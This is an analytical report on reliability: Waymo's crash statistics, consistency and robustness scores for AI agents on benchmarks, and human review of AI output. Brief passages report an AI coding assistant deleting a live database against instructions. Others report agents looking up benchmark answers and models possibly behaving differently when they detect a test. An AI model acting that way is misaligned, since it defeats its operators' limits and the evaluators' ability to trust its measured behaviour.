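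At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5.2% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to reach that confidence. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so the right rate for these cities may be different.

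Waymo agrees that its cars have not driven far enough to support a statistical conclusion about deaths. It instead cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, provided the simulated road users were realistic.

If Waymo's cars do prevent 80% of deaths, the company could probably demonstrate it by the end of 2027 at its present mileage.

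### Which human drivers?

Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a standard for driverless cars. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than the average car and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Comparing Waymo with newer cars made little difference, but the comparison rests on only two injury claims against Waymo.

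A group of human drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. Careful drivers surely do better than average, but probably not by that much, so comparing Waymo with them would shrink the estimated safety benefit without removing it.

Professional drivers would be another reasonable comparison group. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco, but at that time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator.

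The baseline also has to match the places where the cars drive. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its taxis spend more time. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should if its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do.

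### Crashes that nobody reports

Driverless car companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, while many human drivers don't call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would drop from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but Waymo's rate is well below the human rate even without it.

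Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed Waymo's trivial crashes. They read the reports on 736 crashes of driverless and supervised cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They concluded that the person would or might have called in 22% of the crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

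The judgements are subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree or all three had to settle the case together. The results also differ from Waymo's in some cities, as the figures in Collision Repair Mag show:

| City | Injury crashes (Waymo, through June 2026) | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS, through 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
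| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin figure from IIHS means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain, but Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. If the police there record few minor crashes, human drivers would look safer in the IIHS comparison than they are. The two studies also measure different outcomes in different years.

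Driverless taxis have another advantage in injury statistics, because they are often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

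Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply about crash rates, which Jang did not measure.

### Software that keeps changing

Waymo's analysis combines all its driverless miles, although the software and even the vehicles have changed over that time. Waymo justifies this by saying that smaller samples give less certain results and that most of the miles are recent. It had driven only about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, so more than four fifths of the total does come from the following 18 months.

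A shortage of data is no longer a strong reason to pool injury crashes from different periods. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At the human rate, that distance would have produced about 190 injury crashes, enough to compare that quarter by itself with human driving. The company publishes its mileage by city but not by software version, so outsiders can't easily check whether a new version is worse than the last.

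Waymo assesses each new version before release, presents the evidence in a safety case, and later uses the crash record to check that process. This approach is reasonable, but the crash record averages over many versions, so a good record cannot show that the newest one is safe.

### Help from remote staff

A Waymo car can request information from a person at a remote centre when it meets a confusing situation. Waymo says this remote assistance is part of the design and has helped the company expand safely. It also says an outside audit found the programme in line with good practice.

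The crash record therefore describes the cars together with their remote staff. For passengers and pedestrians, that is the right thing to measure. But the record can't show how the software would perform alone, or what would happen if each employee had to help twice as many cars, as could happen if a power cut stopped many cars at once. The company would need to include the number of available staff in the conditions of its reliability claim.

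Federal data are little help in separating the two. Teoh and colleagues note that one category in the reports covers both people who steer a car remotely and people who only advise it. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, put its driverless crashes in that category, whereas Waymo reported no operator. An analyst who counts only crashes with the operator listed as "none" would therefore select almost only Waymo's.

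### The closed freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, warned that crashes are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity there can differ from those on city streets, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

In April and May 2026, some Waymo cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The rides resumed in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) reports.

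On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Rides on city streets continued.

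Waymo and IIHS both left freeways out of their comparisons, so Waymo's strong record could not have shown whether its cars would recognise a closed freeway.

Freeway crash statistics might have missed the problem too. Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and the cars hit nothing, so those trips would count as successes if failure meant a crash. Crash statistics would also miss many other mistakes. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed school buses with flashing red lights, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets. The definition of failure in a reliability claim for a driverless car should include such mistakes.

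The November closure also tested the earlier repair, and the cars failed. Three cars failing at one closure hardly count as three independent failures, but even one failure after a recall is a good reason to doubt the repair.

WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes two specialists who welcomed the state's decision. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called the incidents "concerning". Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco still considers driverless cars safer than human drivers but thinks they often fail to understand context.

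California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The state has not published a maximum failure rate. If it allowed cars to enter at most one in 1,000 of the closed work zones they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show that its cars met that limit. It could stage or simulate most of them.

### When failure logs lack detail

Evidence from the road also depends on what the company records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and the log might record that a failure occurred but not which kind.

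Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference when there have been no failures, but after one it can make the assessment far too optimistic. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the original claim, while one who takes it into account may need 10 trillion.

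In some cases, the assessor can never regain that confidence. A sceptic might believe that any good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger. After a single missed danger, the sceptic would have to conclude that this monitor isn't a good one, however well it performed afterwards. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of mistake.

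If the type of failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest confidence obtained. Their numbers are illustrative, and their results apply only to periods without a major change in the software or its surroundings. An engineer would therefore want each log entry to include the type of failure, the software version and the driving conditions.

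Public crash reports often lack such detail. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts that companies file. In at least 237 of 512 crashes for which the form listed a police agency, the written account did not mention the police.

### Taking the record to another city

Insurers have to set a price before a driverless fleet has any record in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts with a standard insurance method that mixes a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

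estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z grows with the amount of local driving. The data cover 648 Waymo crashes of any severity in about 116 million miles, an average of 5.59 per million miles. Austin had 10.15 per million over only 7 million miles, so its weight is about 0.12 and its estimated rate is 6.1. Phoenix had 2.90 per million over 47 million miles, so its weight is about 0.46 and its estimated rate is 4.4.

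For a city with no driverless-car record, Jang gives more weight to data from places that resemble it. A neural network learns to judge similarity from road maps, population data and human crash records. It rates Boston as similar to San Francisco, and Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix.

| New city | Median forecast (crashes per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 |
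| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |

The top of Miami's interval is about 250 times the bottom. The medians are also doubtful, since all three are less than half the lowest rate in the four existing cities.

When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, the similarity measure did no better than treating all the cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggest that a good chance of detecting a benefit, if there is one, would require about twelve cities. Data from local driving would help sooner. After a million miles in Miami, the median forecast would fall to 0.30 if there were no crashes and rise to 2.13 if there were three.

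Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a new city for its cars. This was close to its average elsewhere. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said that such consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions.

The evidence on serious injuries in Atlanta is much weaker. Waymo had no such crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. Success in Atlanta also doesn't show how the cars would do in Boston or Denver in winter, since none of the five cities in Waymo's analysis gets much snow.

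## How can benchmarks measure consistency and tolerance of disturbances?

Waymo's record covers millions of miles of similar driving, so it includes mistakes in situations its cars usually handle well. But benchmark results for language-model agents often come from a single run of each task. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. It may rebook a passenger correctly today and charge the wrong fare for an identical request tomorrow, and an evaluator who ran the task once would see only one of these results.

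### One success, or success every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. Over k runs, the probabilities are

at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in every run: p^k

Pass@k is the probability that a system succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. Evaluators average each measure over all the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for several solutions and keeps one that works, while pass^k is more useful to an airline, whose customers expect the right refund on the first attempt.

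Two hypothetical agents both score 90% on a benchmark. The erratic one has a 90% chance of solving any given task each time it tries, while the steady one always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for one run | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |

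Any other agent with an average success rate of 90% would succeed in all eight runs on between 43% and 90% of the tasks.

Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, reports that the best agents of 2024 completed fewer than half of its tasks, and only about 25% when they had to succeed at the same task eight times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would succeed all eight times on only 0.4% of them. The agents must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

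Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a newer comparison of 18 models on routine business tasks, ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first. GPT-5.5 solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs, and about 60% on the most generous scoring. The small gap suggests that it mostly failed the same tasks each time, since an agent with a 60% chance on every task would have solved only 8% of them in all five runs. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in such findings.

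Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report whether an agent succeeds in all of k runs, as well as its average success rate. But five runs show little about any one task. If an agent succeeds in all five, the rule for tests without failures gives 95% confidence only that it fails that task at most 45% of the time.

### A score for consistency

The most detailed attempt to measure such differences is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They work at Princeton University, released a first version in February 2026 and later revised it. Their score for outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

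(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The steady agent scores 1, because a task that it always fails counts as just as consistent as one that it always solves.

Those are long-run values. With only five runs per task, the score tends to be too high, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, and the erratic agent would average about 0.71.

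The first version of the formula mistakenly gave a task a score of zero whenever its runs disagreed at all. The team corrected this after four readers pointed it out. The old scores are still useful because they amount to the share of tasks on which every run gave the same result. For 13 models on 26 airline tasks, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page from March 2026 gives shares equivalent to 8 to 20 tasks, so even the most consistent model gave mixed results on six.

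### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

| Dimension | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently |
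| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and is higher for the tasks it solves |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm could be |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that may require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People answer more than 90% of such questions correctly. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the right state. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

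Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero. The results still varied, since computers can round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy the server is. A company that uses a higher temperature may see more variation. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

The measures improved unevenly between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which were released four months apart. The τ-bench figures are from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures are from the university's *Benchmark* page for that test.

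| Measure | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Match between confidence and success rate | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy kept despite tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
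| Accuracy kept with changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy kept with reworded requests | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many tasks as its predecessor but was hardly more consistent. Its confidence matched its average success rate more closely, but was slightly worse at distinguishing the tasks it failed from those it solved. A company needs that distinction if it wants to send doubtful cases to a person. It is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the metric Epic used for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

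Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency score was 0.71 for its mix of actions but 0.53 for their order. A varying order may not matter to a user who wants only the answer, but an auditor would have to check a different procedure each time.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The formula also contributes, because it counts repeated failure as consistency and so gives models that fail most tasks a high minimum score. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, solved only 12.9% of the tasks but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, well above GPT-5.5. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55, however erratic it is, while the minimum at 62.8%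 accuracy is 0.07. Outcome consistency is therefore only partly independent of accuracy, although the paper describes its measures as independent of it. The measure works best for comparing models with similar accuracy.

### Why safety has its own score

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

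On τ-bench, a language model checked the record of each conversation for broken rules. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of its tasks. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* implies a figure of 64% for that older model, so rule-following has improved. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models.

Both figures depend on the judge, GPT-4o, which is much weaker than some of the models it assessed. The team lists this as a limitation and wants people to check such judgements in future.

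### How severe were the disturbances?

To test robustness, the team disturbed the tasks in three ways, and the strength of each disturbance affects what a high score means.

In the first test, a program injected faults, usually timeouts or error messages, into 20% of the agent's tool calls. But according to the published code, the program itself then retried each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so faults would reach the agent in about 2% of calls. With ten calls per task, about four tasks in five would contain no visible fault.

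Fourteen of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA in this test, but the test was mild. It also included few of the most misleading faults, since truncated, malformed and empty replies together made up only a tenth of all faults, or about one call in 500. An error message indicates that something went wrong, whereas an empty list may lead an agent to tell the customer that there are no flights.

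In the second test, the team changed the format of the data. For example, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Most models still performed well, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that real systems change in more ways than this.

For the third test, GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. On GAIA, five of the 15 models lost over a quarter of their accuracy, but most recent models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think the rewrites lowered accuracy less on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, while a slight misreading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

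Rewording a request without changing its difficulty is hard. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one rewritten version, the user asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent a step. Some of the measured differences may therefore come from changes in difficulty, so evaluators should have people check the rewritten requests.

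The scores also compare only total accuracy before and after a disturbance. If an agent failed ten tasks that it used to solve but solved ten that it used to fail, its score would still be 1, even though the change would be a problem for a company that relied on the first ten.

Rabanser and colleagues applied one kind of disturbance at a time. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) proposes measuring how success depends jointly on the number of repeated runs, the amount of change to the task and the rate of tool faults. Suppose an agent normally solves 90% of tasks, and keeps 90% of that accuracy when users reword their requests and 95% when tools fail. If the two effects multiply, it would solve 77% of tasks under both. If it had the same chance on every task, it would succeed five times in a row only 27% of the time. A combined test can show whether the effects multiply or make each other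 worse.

### Limits of the Princeton results

The two benchmarks cover a small sample of the tasks agents do, and the team used only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the program that gives the model tools and returns the tools' results to it. A better scaffold might retry failed steps or check an answer before submitting it, which could change every score in the table.

The team also had to close several leaks in its GAIA set-up. Some agents could have read the correct answers in a file stored next to the task, and many found copies online. This would have distorted consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the answer will be right every time. File paths also contained the benchmark's name, from which a model could infer that it was being tested. A model that suspects this may behave differently than it would in real use, so its results may not carry over even if the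 tasks are realistic.

In late November 2026, the Princeton University team's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed the same 15 models. None was newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026, so the scores don't show how reliable the current best models are.

### Comparison with the ISO definition

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency, but it never performs "as required", so it is completely unreliable by the ISO definition. It is reliable only in the psychologists' sense, like the bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much. A model that fails most tasks can also get a high overall reliability score. One model solved only 25.7% of the GAIA tasks but scored 0.82 for overall reliability, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5.

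Rabanser and colleagues offer a working set of measures and do not claim to redefine reliability. They argue that engineers can't yet apply the classical definition to agents, for three reasons. People disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance when an agent gets the right result by breaking a rule. An agent has no fixed operational profile, because nobody can list all the requests and websites it will encounter. Its operating conditions also keep changing as developers update the software around it.

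These are good reasons not to state a failure probability for a general-purpose assistant. They are weaker for a single service, such as the one in Zhao's billing example, where the company can settle all three points. The company can then estimate a probability of failure in the classical way and use the Princeton measures to learn what kinds of failure to expect.

Measuring success in all of k runs repeats the same task, whereas an agent in use handles a stream of different tasks, so the measure is less close to the ISO definition than it seems. If eight customers each bring a randomly chosen task, the steady agent and the erratic agent both have a 43% chance of serving all of them correctly, which makes them equally reliable for this airline by the ISO definition.

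The airline can improve the two agents in different ways. The steady agent always fails the same tasks, so the airline can send those to a person. The erratic agent can fail on any task, but the airline could run it three times and take the majority answer, which would be right 97% of the time if the runs were independent. Voting would not help the steady agent. It works for questions whose answers a program can compare, but it is harder to arrange for actions such as refunds, which the airline can't issue three times in order to compare the results.

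### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure consistency separately from accuracy, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when an agent succeeds on every task. They say that current agents are far from doing so on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

Some evidence supports the sceptic. When scores are averaged over the two benchmarks, the six most accurate models on the dashboard are also the six most reliable overall. The difference between steady and erratic agents also shrinks as accuracy rises. At 99% accuracy, even an erratic agent would succeed in all eight runs 92% of the time. Agents may eventually handle tasks such as airline refunds almost perfectly, because these tasks, unlike benchmarks, do not get harder.

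The team's main conclusion that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability also depends partly on the scale used. Average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most models score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. However, the worst model falls 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score and the best falls 0.13 short, less than half as much, which is a substantial difference.

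Accuracy under normal conditions can't replace a test with disturbances. The most accurate model on GAIA solved 79.2% of the tasks, and another solved 73.3%. On reworded requests, the first kept 88% of its accuracy and the second 96%, so both solved about 70%. A company that chose the first model for its six-point lead could lose that advantage when users phrased their requests differently.

### How the required success rate changes what a model can do

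The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete, and its results show how much shorter those tasks must be when a higher success rate is required. foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that researchers first record how long human experts take for each task. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

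In February 2026, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Extending that curve gives a rough estimate of the horizon at higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
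|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | About 14 minutes, if the curve continues |
| 99% | About 9 seconds, if the curve continues |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks could distort them badly. The top of the range is also uncertain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. Newer models have longer horizons, but a user who needs 99% success still can't rely on the 50% figure.

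The drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is steeper than it would be if longer tasks only gave the model more chances to slip. With a constant failure rate per hour, a 50% horizon of 14 hours and 30 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and 40 minutes, but the actual figure is less than a quarter of that. Some fairly short tasks must therefore be hard for the model for reasons other than their length.

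An 80% horizon of about an hour could mean that the model succeeds in four out of five attempts at any one-hour task, or that it always solves 80% of such tasks and never solves the others. To find out which, an evaluator would have to run each task several times and report the results for each task.

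## Does a human in the loop make outcomes more reliable?

An agent that fails one task in five may still be useful if somebody checks its work before the work takes effect. Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when a person reviews its output, makes the final decision or can take over.

With a human in the loop, the outcome can be more or less reliable than the model, because people correct some of the model's mistakes but sometimes replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Patients care about the outcome, because they want the right diagnosis whether the software or the doctor found it.

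### Four designs

| Design | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | Accepts or changes each answer | A doctor considers a model's suggested diagnosis before deciding |
| Referral of uncertain cases | Handles only the cases that the model passes on | An airline's agent sends unclear refund requests to an employee |
| Independent double reading | Judges the case without seeing the model's answer, and a further person or a meeting settles disagreements | A radiologist and a program each read the same scan |
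| Takeover in real time | Watches the system work and steps in when it goes wrong | A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car |

Many systems combine these designs. In breast screening, for example, software may select which images need a second radiologist and mark suspicious areas for both radiologists.

### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose that a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overturns a share w of its correct outputs. The share of wrong outcomes is then

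e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer overturns 2% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 50 errors, and the reviewer overturns 19 of the 950 correct answers. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, ten remain, so 29 outcomes are wrong, or 2.9%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, 35 errors remain and 54 outcomes are wrong, or 5.4%, which is worse than the 5% without review. In this example, review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if the reviewer catches more than 38% of the model's errors.

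Review becomes harder to justify as the model improves. A model that errs in 1% of cases makes ten errors in 1,000, while the same reviewer changes about 20 correct answers to wrong ones. Even if the reviewer caught all ten errors, the number of wrong outcomes would double. A review procedure that reduced errors with last year's model may therefore add errors with this year's.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which may be inappropriate. If the model's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are unnecessary follow-up scans, a hospital might accept an error rate of 5.4% because missed cancers would fall from 50 to 35.

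### What experiments with people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

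On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

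| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. In the hotel-review task, participants did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

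Most of those AI systems were not generative. A successor by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis allow the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each step. Results varied so much between experiments in both analyses that the averages are a poor forecast for any particular hospital or airline.

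Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, too few for a firm conclusion, but the 2026 analysis found a significant association. Something else may explain that association, since experiments that divide the work can differ from the rest in other ways.

People can also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

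A different procedure gave better results on the same cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4 analyse each case separately. The system then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted group. The AI clearly improved the doctors' scores, but the trial doesn't show that doctors using it did better than the AI alone.

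### Why two readers can miss the same case

In theory, independent double reading greatly reduces the number of missed cancers. If a radiologist and a program each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

But some tumours are hard for everybody to see. Suppose that 10% of cancers are invisible to both readers, and that each reader independently misses one in nine of the others. Each still misses 20% in total, but together they miss about 11%, nearly three times the 4% you get by multiplying their miss rates. Similarly, the programmers' separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

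An assessor therefore needs to know how often the reviewer is right when the model is wrong, and cannot infer this from the reviewer's ordinary success rate. A radiologist who finds 90% of all collapsed lungs may find far fewer of those that the classifier missed, since both may overlook small collapses.

Seeing the model's answer can lower that figure further. Sánchez reports an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, and so had not marked, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The experiment was small, and its organisers had deliberately included many AI errors.

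The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of their cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answer, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. Such agreement provides little independent support for the doctor's diagnosis.

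Some screening studies hide the AI's result so that radiologists judge the images independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI read each image as a third reader and the two radiologists did not see its score. If the score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) similarly used AI as an extra reader after ordinary double reading, and it found additional cancers. However, such designs don't save any reading time.

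### Referring cases by confidence

Referral saves time because the model handles most cases alone. The designers choose a confidence threshold, and the model passes every case below it to a person. Suppose that a model processes 10,000 cases, of which it gets 500 wrong:

| Model's confidence | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 500 | 200 |
| 70–90% | 1,000 | 150 |
| 90–99% | 2,500 | 100 |
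| Above 99% | 6,000 | 50 |

The next table shows the results at different thresholds with the better of the two reviewers above, who catches 80% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs.

| Cases referred | Number referred | Errors that nobody reviews | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 500 (5.0%) |
| Confidence below 70% | 500 | 300 | 346 (3.5%) |
| Confidence below 90% | 1,500 | 150 | 243 (2.4%) |
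| Confidence below 99% | 4,000 | 50 | 211 (2.1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 290 (2.9%) |

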